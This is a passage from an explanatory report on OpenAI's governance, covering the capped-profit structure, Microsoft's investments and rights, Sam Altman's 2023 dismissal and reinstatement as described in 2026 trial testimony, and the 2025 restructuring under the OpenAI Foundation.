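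OpenAI's investment papers began with a warning in a large purple box. A later version told investors that they could lose all their money and that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Heise's *Investments are donations* confirmed that this version appeared on OpenAI's website. The warning named OpenAI Global, LLC, a holding company created in 2023, so the first investors probably did not see this exact wording. The April 2023 agreement for a related company, Aestas, LLC (2023), included a similar notice that the business might never make a profit and could spend all its cash on research.

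Such a warning makes it hard for investors to sue a board that sacrifices profit for the mission, though they can still refuse to invest again.

The last part of the structure was the *capped profit*, a limit on what each investor could receive. Any return above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. In 2020 remarks quoted in the open letter Not For Private Gain, Altman explained the cap by saying that if OpenAI succeeded, it might capture an enormous share of all future value, and he thought it would not be acceptable for one group of investors to have that.

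The University of Michigan's endowment, for example, invested $20 million before Microsoft's first investment. The Next Web reported that court exhibits listed a "target redemption" value of $2 billion for the endowment's stake, and took this to be what the stake was then worth. The figure is exactly 100 times the investment, so it is more likely to be the cap. Under such a cap, the university would have kept the first $2 billion of any return and the nonprofit would have received the rest, which would have been $1 billion of a $3 billion return.

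A cap this high would affect investors only if OpenAI became one of the most successful investments in history. In July 2019 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote that her own company's cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies, and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". But without any cap the nonprofit would have had no claim on an extreme success, the case that Altman said worried him.

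### Microsoft's three investments

Microsoft had almost dropped OpenAI in early 2018. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that the lab treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning just a source of chips. He changed his mind after studying how far Google had pulled ahead in training AI models. In June 2019 Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. Scott warned that building a comparable programme alone would be "time-consuming and risky", GeekWire reported from the trial. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, wanted the company to develop its own AI instead.

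The fullest public account of the contracts comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigated whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. The table draws on the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The CMA withheld the figure for 2021, so that one comes from GeekWire.

| | July 2019 | March 2021 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $1 billion | Up to $2 billion | $10 billion |
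| Who could sell the partnership's new technology | Microsoft only | Microsoft and, within limits, OpenAI | Microsoft and, within limits, OpenAI |
| Microsoft's right to appoint a nonprofit director | Yes, never used | Yes, never used | None |

Microsoft built supercomputers for OpenAI and was its exclusive supplier of computing. Under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to buy those supercomputers and run all its models and services on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI therefore spent much of the money it raised on computing from Microsoft, its largest investor. Hood had predicted in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it computing than from any capped return.

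Microsoft also gained increasing access to OpenAI's technology. When the partnership began, Brockman insisted that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse if a licence conflicted with its mission (Fortune, 2019). By 2023 Microsoft held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, though OpenAI could still use it too. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that this licence included AGI. The CMA found that it did not, and Piedmont Exedra's report of Nadella's testimony also dates Microsoft's rights to AGI from 2025.

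The 2023 deal also let Microsoft place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and later one for every ten people OpenAI employed. They could teach Microsoft how OpenAI's models worked, which a licence alone might not do. Nadella had reason to want that knowledge, having written in April 2022 that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He was referring to the 1980s, when IBM relied on Microsoft for its personal computers' software and Microsoft became the more powerful company.

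Microsoft's financial return had a limit too. In a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, its president, Brad Smith, put the return at $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times, according to GeekWire. Some news reports called this figure a projection and others a target. The contract called it a "target redemption amount", and it worked as a cap because the nonprofit would receive whatever remained once every investor had reached theirs. From 2025 the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year until OpenAI had paid it, reaching about $191 billion after four years (92 × 1.2⁴). Nadella told the court that the return could just as well have been zero or negative.

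The rising caps mattered most to the nonprofit, which would receive very little unless OpenAI was spectacularly successful. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that OpenAI would have to earn $275 billion before it had paid everyone their target amount. The nonprofit's share of that sum was $6.08 billion, about 2 per cent. Everything above $275 billion would belong to the nonprofit, but if that threshold grew by 20 per cent a year, it would pass $570 billion after four years.

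### Whether Microsoft owned 49 per cent

Investors in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, including Microsoft, received a share of future profits up to a cap and no vote on management decisions (Fortune, 2025). Press reports often said that Microsoft owned 49 per cent of OpenAI, and Fortune (2023) called its holding a "(barely) minority stake" in the subsidiary. In an ordinary company, a 49 per cent shareholding would have given Microsoft 49 per cent of the votes for directors and an uncapped claim to the same fraction of the company's value. The restructuring of October 2025 replaced the capped profit shares with ordinary equity.

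The 49 per cent was therefore at most a share of profits, and even that is unconfirmed, because the CMA gave no percentage in the published version of its decision. The figure also does not match Microsoft's share of the target amounts, which was about a third ($92 billion of $275 billion).

Microsoft's share of the capital gave it much more power. The 2019 agreement required the limited partners' approval for "major decisions", including any merger, dissolution, payout to partners or change in the company's structure. The partners voted in proportion to the money they had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent, so it could block any of these decisions alone, while the other investors could not block one even together. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that its share of the capital had at one point reached 98 per cent, and that it had never refused a request for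 approval.

### What investors could and could not do by mid-2023

Microsoft could veto a merger but had no vote on who ran the company. It had no seat on the nonprofit's board and no longer had the right to appoint a director. The directors could dismiss Altman without asking Microsoft or telling it beforehand. Smaller investors such as Khosla were in an even weaker position because they supplied no computing and had contributed too little to decide a vote.

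The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019, and Microsoft admitted this. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, but the CMA's published decision leaves out the details that might explain why. The CMA found that Microsoft's influence, though strong, fell short of control. OpenAI still chose which models to build, and in August 2023 it launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's customers.

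OpenAI and Microsoft depended on each other. OpenAI could not easily find another supplier, and Microsoft could not afford one supercomputer for OpenAI and a second for its own researchers. Nadella called the investment a "one-way door" and said Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". Microsoft therefore needed OpenAI to remain stable, but it had no formal way to ensure that OpenAI's leadership would be stable.

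### How Altman became the link to investors

Musk was the main funder at first, and his name helped attract others. But Altman negotiated the Microsoft computing deal in 2016, and he took over fundraising after Musk left. At a dinner in 2018 he told Scott that he was raising $500 million, that Hoffman was investing, and that he was leaving the start-up incubator Y Combinator to run OpenAI full time. Some of his ties to funders were also personal. Fortune (2023) found from public records that Michigan's endowment invested in Altman's own venture capital fund as well as in OpenAI.

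During negotiations in February 2021, shortly after a group of employees had left and founded Anthropic, Altman wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In 2022 he told employees that OpenAI needed to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, and that this requirement came from Nadella and Scott. The company expanded its sales efforts in response. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, recorded Altman's statement in her notes. Her evidence about Microsoft's condition is second-hand, because she and the other employees were relying on what Altman told them.

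The nonprofit's directors sometimes knew less than the investors did. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. Altman said that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about this release. In January 2023, he texted Nadella to ask whether he had a preference about when to start charging for ChatGPT. Nadella replied that sooner was better, and OpenAI introduced a subscription on 1 February.

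Microsoft did not necessarily invest because of Altman. Nadella testified that he and Scott decided to invest because they thought OpenAI's research on large language models was more promising than other approaches. That research depended on Sutskever and his colleagues. Scott and Murati also connected the two companies. But Altman was the one person who dealt regularly with Microsoft's leaders, ran the staff and sat on the board. If the directors dismissed him, they would have to reassure an investor that they barely knew and that supplied nearly all of OpenAI's computing.

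## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back the following Wednesday. They gave the public almost no reasons, so early press accounts relied heavily on unnamed sources. Much more came out under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Sutskever gave a deposition in October 2025, and jurors at the 2026 trial heard testimony from him, Altman, Murati, Nadella, Toner and McCauley. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). It made no finding on whether Altman had misled the board.

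### The evidence against Altman

The nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, who chaired the board, worked for the company. The outside directors were Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; McCauley, a management scientist at the research organisation RAND; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. They needed Sutskever's support to dismiss Altman, because without it the board would have split three to three.

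Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, 97.9 WEVE reported. He had discussed it "for a long time" with Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. When he took his concerns to the outside directors, they asked him for supporting screenshots. Sutskever said in his deposition that the request most likely came from D'Angelo (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

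Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo that on its first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo only to the outside directors, in an email set to disappear once read, because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions he would "find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

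Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check what she told him with the other people involved. For example, the memo included a claim about why Altman had left Y Combinator, which Murati had passed on from a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Another passage concerned a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo and what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, thought about it. Sutskever did not speak to Kwon, and admitted in his deposition that he had not really known whether Altman supported the review. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

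The memo therefore contained less independent evidence than its length might suggest. Murati later supported part of it in video testimony played at the trial, where she said that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). In November 2023 the public knew her as the executive who replaced Altman and then called for his return, not as the main source of the evidence against him.

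The directors were also quarrelling among themselves. In October 2023, Toner and colleagues published a paper that praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off elsewhere. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) reports that Altman feared a director's criticism could cause OpenAI legal trouble and wanted an apology. Sutskever thought that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board and at one point supported the idea, but within weeks he voted with her to dismiss Altman.

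### From Friday to Wednesday

At noon on 17 November Altman joined a video call with all the directors except Brockman. They told him that he had lost his job and his seat on the board. Piedmont Exedra reported that the vote was 4–0 and that the directors had relied partly on Sutskever's memo. They made Murati interim chief executive and said in a public statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Brockman resigned in protest, though Fried and Reiter cite one report that the board had already removed and demoted him.

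Microsoft learned of the decision only moments before the public did. Nadella testified that he was "pretty surprised, to say the least", and that a director should have contacted him first because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and partner. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported that he tried to find out more from the directors but could not get clear answers. Microsoft said publicly the same day that it remained committed to OpenAI and its new leadership.

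Over the weekend Microsoft pressed privately for Altman's return, according to press reports that Fried and Reiter cite. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm that was preparing to buy shares from OpenAI's staff, campaigned for his return along with other investors. Altman and OpenAI's senior managers negotiated directly with the board.

The managers told the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. Kwon said it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". Sutskever remembered Toner replying, even more directly than this, that the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission. He testified that he could imagine this being true in extreme circumstances, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

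On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch. In a memo to employees, the four remaining directors called Altman's dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team.

In a letter on Monday, more than 90 per cent of the staff said they would leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. They wrote that the way the board had dismissed him had "jeopardized all of this work", and accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith. Fried and Reiter count 700 signatures from 770 employees, while Hwang and Lund give 730. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever also posted online that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

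Hwang and Lund place Microsoft's job offer after the letter in which employees threatened to leave, while Fried and Reiter place it before. The second order is more likely, since the signatories named Microsoft as the company they would join. If so, the employees already had the offer when they made the threat.

Nadella also began to ask for changes at the top of OpenAI that Monday. "Surprises are bad", he said in an interview (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

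On Wednesday 22 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings. It gave up that right in July 2024 because of concerns about competition law.

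### The outside review and the choice of new directors

Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, and he faced an investigation into his conduct (Meyer, 2023, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*). The law firm WilmerHale carried it out, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers found that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

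Altman rejoined the board when the review ended. The new board had overseen the review and released only a summary, so outsiders could not judge the evidence behind its conclusions.

The trial revealed that Microsoft had helped shape the new board. During the crisis, Nadella discussed possible directors by text with Altman, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist who had been on Amazon's board. He testified that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. Scott's view of Greene was a "strong, strong no", according to newly unredacted messages reported by GeekWire. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, and she joined the board in March 2024.

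Nadella said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Taylor testified that, formally, the outgoing directors appointed their successors. Even if both statements are true, Microsoft may still have strongly influenced the choice. The directors were trying to save a company that could not run without Microsoft's computing, so they had little reason to choose someone Microsoft opposed. In the messages, Altman also discussed who should join the board that would supervise him.

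Musk's lawyers contrasted the departed directors' knowledge of AI safety with the commercial backgrounds of Nadella's candidates. Nadella acknowledged he had proposed mostly general business leaders. According to Luciano-Adams, Nadella did not think "the challenge was safety". He wanted directors experienced enough to make sure OpenAI did not "blow up".

### Whether the directors had good reason to act

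Toner testified that no single incident had caused the dismissal. The directors had seen a pattern of behaviour involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", Fortune (2026) reported. McCauley also testified to concerns about Altman's truthfulness.

The case for dismissing Altman is that directors cannot supervise a company if they cannot rely on what its chief executive tells them, even if no single lie is serious. OpenAI's board was supposed to supervise the development of a technology that its members thought might endanger humanity. The directors had already learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and now two of Altman's most senior colleagues were telling them that he misled his own executives.

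The directors also had a reason to keep their plans secret, since Sutskever expected Altman to stop the discussions if he heard about them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard Law Review note, quotes one director as saying afterwards that the goal had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". As directors of a nonprofit, they owed their duty to that mission, and every investor had agreed in writing that it came first.

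Hwang and Lund are much less sympathetic. OpenAI was doing very well, and they consider it unthinkable that an ordinary company would dismiss a productive and innovative chief executive for a lack of candour. They think the directors acted out of little more than "bruised egos", and point to the quarrel over Toner's paper and to Sutskever's anger when OpenAI promoted another employee to his level. People at Microsoft took a similar view. On the Sunday, Scott told colleagues in an email published by Internal Tech Emails (2026) that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". Nadella suggested in court that jealousy or poor communication might have played a part.

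Sutskever himself was among the sharpest critics of the process, calling it "rushed" and blaming the board's inexperience. The directors had a long memo that drew heavily on one executive's account, and they dismissed Altman before hearing his answer to it. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so", he replied. When the lawyer said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that.

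Hwang and Lund drafted their article before most of this testimony. The testimony makes injured pride a weaker explanation, because Sutskever's doubts about Altman went back at least a year, long before Toner published her paper, and Murati had complaints of her own. But it strengthens the criticism of how the directors handled the dismissal. They had grounds for distrusting Altman but did too little to test the evidence or prepare for the reaction.

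The witnesses testified mainly about honesty and management, which also complicates the early press accounts of a fight between people who wanted to sell AI quickly and people who feared it. Sutskever did raise safety, writing in his memo that Altman had created an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". But the complaint was about how Altman treated people and information rather than about one dangerous product.

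### How far investors' pressure explains the reversal

Investors had no right to stop the dismissal. Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that the directors needed nobody's consent, including Microsoft's. Investors could still refuse to put in more money, Thrive could decline to buy the employees' shares, and all of them could try to persuade the directors.

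Investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman reinstated. On Sunday the board hired Shear and repeated that it would not take Altman back. Direct pressure from investors had failed, even with the support of OpenAI's senior managers. By Wednesday the board had agreed to Altman's return. The two big changes in between were Microsoft's public job offer and the staff's letter.

Any company can hire people who want to leave another, so Microsoft did not need investor rights to make that offer. But few companies could have made it as convincing, because Microsoft owned the supercomputers on which OpenAI ran its models and held a licence to its technology. A team that moved there could have continued much of the same work. Nadella boasted that year that "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything".

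Within a day of the dismissal, Microsoft's lawyers had completed the paperwork for a subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. The plan included taking over employees' OpenAI shares, at an estimated cost of about $25 billion. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) attributed the estimate to one of OpenAI's co-founders, while the American Bazaar reported that it was Microsoft's own and that Nadella had given it in his testimony. The sum was nearly twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had agreed to invest in OpenAI since 2019.

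Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, People Matters reported. He told the court that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or going to Google or Musk's xAI: "We wanted to hang on to the band." This is plausible and does not conflict with reports that Microsoft pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft would keep the team whether they returned to OpenAI or joined Microsoft, and its offer to hire them put pressure on the board whether or not Nadella asked for anything.

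Luciano-Adams reported that Toner testified the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors, who had to reconsider how best to serve the mission. She said it made the employees' threat more credible and gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back.

Her reasoning also helps to explain why directors who had been willing to see OpenAI collapse changed their minds within days. If the company closed, its work might stop or slow down, but if the staff moved to Microsoft, they would continue the same work for a company whose directors owed their duty to shareholders, and the nonprofit would have no say. Letting OpenAI fail would have done little for safety in that case. Toner had an interest in presenting the retreat as a principled decision, but the timing supports her account, because the board held out against the investors until the offer and the letter arrived.

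### Whether employees acted to protect their shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats employees with shares as the decisive group, with Microsoft as their ally. Its title comes from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why listed companies abandon their social commitments. In their example, a bidder offers to buy a "clean" company and raise its profits by making it "dirty", for instance by polluting more. Each small shareholder knows that their decision will hardly affect the outcome, so they sell even if they would prefer the company to stay clean. Directors who want to avoid such a takeover make the company dirty themselves.

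The usual remedy is to give shareholders less power, as OpenAI had done, but the note argues that this protected the company against the wrong people. OpenAI paid employees partly in shares and gave Microsoft, its main supplier, a claim on future profits. These "superstakeholders" can do more damage than ordinary shareholders because the company cannot operate without skilled researchers and computing power. The note suggests that the directors may have misjudged the reaction to the dismissal because they had no shareholders to answer to and were far removed from the staff's daily concerns.

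In November 2023 many OpenAI employees were waiting to sell shares, which they had had few earlier opportunities to do. Thrive's planned tender offer valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion earlier in the year. The note describes this as an increase of almost 300 per cent in the value of employees' shares, but the increase was about 176 per cent if the number of shares stayed the same.

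After the dismissal, outside investors began to withdraw from purchases of employees' shares, and some considered valuing their own stakes in OpenAI at zero. Investors had no vote on the board's decision, but they could make it very expensive for the employees, on whom the board depended. The sale of employees' shares to Thrive went ahead in February 2024, three months after Altman's return.

This is good evidence that employees had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, but not that they signed for that reason. The note's account of the episode is explicitly speculative. One might test that account by comparing employees with large holdings to those with small ones, but more than nine in ten signed, so there would be little difference to explain.

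If employees expected Microsoft to take over their shares at a fair price, they could have protected much of their wealth by leaving, without bringing Altman back. It is unclear how much they knew about this part of Microsoft's offer. The offer would have made their threat to leave easier to carry out, but it does not explain why they preferred to stay at OpenAI under Altman.

Sutskever testified that, the day after the dismissal, he was not worried about losing his own shares. His lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth, and he was only one of the signatories, in an unusual position because he was also a director. Altman's power over the board came partly from other people who thought the value of their shares depended on him. It did not come from ownership, since his only stake in OpenAI was an indirect one through Y Combinator.

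The note proposes ways to make staff less dependent on profit. A lab could give employees more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if it did not. But safety is hard to measure, and whoever measured it would have great influence over pay. These awards also typically run for three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. A lab could instead borrow from lenders who care about its mission and use the money to pay staff in cash, but few lenders would accept low returns on the sums that AI companies need.

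### Loyalty, the mission and fear of collapse

Hwang and Lund draw almost the opposite lesson from the letter. They argue that employees who believe in a nonprofit's mission will watch over its leaders and resist bad decisions, partly filling the role that shareholders have in an ordinary company. On this view, OpenAI's staff were defending the mission when they forced the board to back down, because the directors were about to destroy the organisation that pursued it.

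Some evidence suggests that OpenAI attracted people for reasons other than money. Wojciech Zaremba, a founding researcher, turned down offers of two to three times his market value to join in 2015. But OpenAI was then a charity and had no shares of its own to give. Hwang and Lund cite research suggesting that financial rewards can weaken people's commitment to a purpose, which makes OpenAI in 2023 an awkward example for their theory.

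Another problem is their comparison with Amazon, which in 2018 refused a demand from 450 employees to stop selling facial recognition software to the police. Hwang and Lund conclude that staff have more power to defend a mission when no shareholders are pushing for profit. But OpenAI's employees wanted the same thing as its investors and main supplier, whereas Amazon's were asking their employer to give up sales. The letter shows that a united staff can defeat a nonprofit's board, but not that they could have defeated the investors. Hwang and Lund also accept that pressure from employees can sometimes harm an organisation.

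Some employees were probably loyal to Altman personally. He testified that in OpenAI's early days, when it had no shares, he had given employees equity interests of his own, and he spoke of the "incredible team spirit" at the company. Brockman resigned on the first day, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, though he had also just lost his closest ally.

The letter is poor evidence of how widespread such loyalty was, because two of its signatories had supplied the case against Altman. Sutskever had wanted him dismissed and had voted for it. He testified that he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", meaning a last, desperate attempt. Murati also signed, although she later repeated under oath that Altman had not always told her the truth. Other employees with doubts about Altman could have signed too.

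Fear of collapse is also consistent with how quickly the letter spread, since each signature gave other employees more reason to expect an exodus. Employees who cared only about the mission, those who wanted to sell shares and those who simply liked their colleagues would all have had reason to sign, so the high number of signatures is weak evidence of which motive mattered most.

### What difference an explanation might have made

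The directors gave employees little reason to discount these fears. Their statement accused Altman of a serious fault without describing what he had done, and the employee signatories complained about the process as well as the decision. A fuller explanation might have persuaded some employees to wait and made it harder for Sutskever and Murati to change sides, since both would have had to explain what they had told the board.

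Publishing the evidence would have exposed Murati, whom the directors had just put in charge, as the source of most of the screenshots. It would also have invited Altman and others to dispute claims that nobody had checked. Investigating first would have given the directors firmer evidence to publish, but it would have raised the risk of alerting Altman.

The directors could have explained themselves to Microsoft in private. Nadella said that he could not get a straight answer, and within a day he was preparing to hire Altman. Even a convincing explanation might not have changed his plans, because he would still have wanted to keep the researchers away from competitors. It also would not have brought back the buyers for the employees' shares unless they too came to believe that OpenAI could do well under someone else. But a promise from Microsoft to support the new leadership, and not to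 hire people who left, would have removed the most obvious destination for the staff, and the directors never sought one before they acted.

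## Investors' conditions and OpenAI's new structure, 2024 to October 2025

After Altman's return, investors still could not vote out OpenAI's board, and the company needed more of their money than before. Over the next two years, investors made some of that money conditional on OpenAI adopting a new legal structure. They received ordinary shares with no limit on profit, but the nonprofit kept control because the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on it.

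### Why investors wanted ordinary shares

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not replace the capped-profit structure within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but the total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

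Fried and Reiter think SoftBank's condition was at least part of the reason for the change, but OpenAI had announced its plan three months before the SoftBank agreement. The terms of the 2024 round probably mattered more at the start, and SoftBank then set a deadline with $20 billion at stake.

A cap on profit costs investors in long shots the most, because they rely on rare, very large successes to pay for many failures. Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into a company that has a 10 per cent chance of returning $30 billion and otherwise returns nothing. The expected return is $3 billion. A cap of seven times the investment would reduce it to 10 per cent of $7 billion, or $0.7 billion, which is less than the investor put in.

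Caps also made stakes in OpenAI hard to compare, since two investors who had paid the same amount in different rounds could have different limits. Ordinary shares are easier to value, sell and eventually list on a stock exchange. OpenAI said it wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Its first plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control, which none of these advantages required.

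### The December 2024 plan and Musk's bid

Under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, the business would become a public benefit corporation without a profit cap, and the nonprofit would be a large shareholder with no control over it. The nonprofit would hire its own staff and support work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of campaigners, cites a January 2025 report that the nonprofit's stake would be worth about $30 billion. That was 9 to 19 per cent of the company, depending on the valuation used.

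On 10 February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of OpenAI. The board rejected the offer within days. Musk owned a competing lab and was already suing to stop the conversion. His lawyers said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI abandoned the conversion.

Musk's bid was more than three times the reported $30 billion, though he was offering to buy control and the lower figure was for shares without it. A charity's directors must not give up its assets for less than they are worth, so a public offer at that price made a $30 billion stake harder to defend to the officials who had to review the deal.

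The nonprofit eventually received shares worth about $130 billion. Much of the increase came from OpenAI's valuation, which had risen to $500 billion by then. But a stake of 9 to 19 per cent would have been worth only $45 billion to $95 billion at that valuation, so the nonprofit also obtained a larger stake.

### How the attorneys general changed the plan

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. Under state law she represents the people a Delaware nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case is all of humanity. Her office hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in his state and ran his own investigation. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

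In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control but kept its plan to remove the profit cap. It told employees that the decision followed conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. But ten days after the reversal, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) told Bonta that the petitioners' filing contained "serious misconceptions".

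Microsoft also had to agree, since it could veto changes to the old structure. It reached a provisional agreement with OpenAI in September 2025, according to The Decoder, and received about 27 per cent of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion. Its old capped claim had a target of $92 billion, so the exchange gave it a more valuable stake on paper and removed the limit on future gains. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

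OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, about two months before SoftBank's deadline. Investors put in another $110 billion in February 2026, which suggests they could accept nonprofit control once the limit on their returns was removed.

### Who owns and controls the company

The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation started with 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft with 27 per cent. Other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47 per cent. Later funding rounds will have reduced the percentage held by any shareholder who did not buy more.

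The published breakdown of shares does not list Altman separately. In September 2024, board chair Bret Taylor said the directors had discussed giving him equity but had not decided to do so or considered a specific figure. According to press reports in October 2025, he received none in the restructuring. Altman therefore has no block of shares to defend his job with, unlike a founder with special voting rights.

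Not For Private Gain compared the result with the 2019 structure and the abandoned plan:

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | A minority shareholder's rights | Appoints all directors; can veto safety decisions and some major transactions |
| Safety decisions | Mission came before profit | Directors would at best balance mission and profit | Directors may consider only the mission |
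| Investors' returns | Capped | No cap | No cap |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2 per cent, plus everything above the caps | About 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, plus a right to more shares |

The Foundation controls the company's board through a special class of share, Class N. Only the Foundation can appoint directors, and it can also remove them. Other shareholders can remove directors too, but only with two-thirds of the votes held outside the Foundation, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Fried and Reiter expect this power to have little effect, because the Foundation can immediately choose the replacements. Not For Private Gain warns that shareholders could still use it against directors who they think take the mission too seriously.

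On most matters, the company's directors must balance shareholders' returns, the mission and the interests of people the company affects, but on safety and security they must consider only the mission. The charter protects them from liability for doing so. The agreement published by the California Department of Justice (2025) also requires the company to give the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee an "effective approval right" over these matters. The committee can stop the release of a model even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

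The scope of this veto is unclear because OpenAI has not published the contract that creates it or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. The veto might cover only the final tests before a release, or it could extend to decisions about research and the supervision of models inside the company.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that he said nobody had resisted. However, the committee consists of part-time directors, and the campaigners found no public evidence that it had its own staff.

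Almost all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. At first, Kolter was the only exception. The California agreement gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board, and in September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page from October 2026, the Foundation then had 11 directors, so nine of them also sat on the company's board.

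Those nine directors must consider only the mission when they act for the Foundation, but on most questions they must also weigh shareholders' interests when they act for the company. The arrangement gives them direct knowledge of the business, but it also means they largely supervise themselves. OpenAI must train them every year on the difference between the two roles, though training cannot make their oversight independent.

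### What the nonprofit gave up

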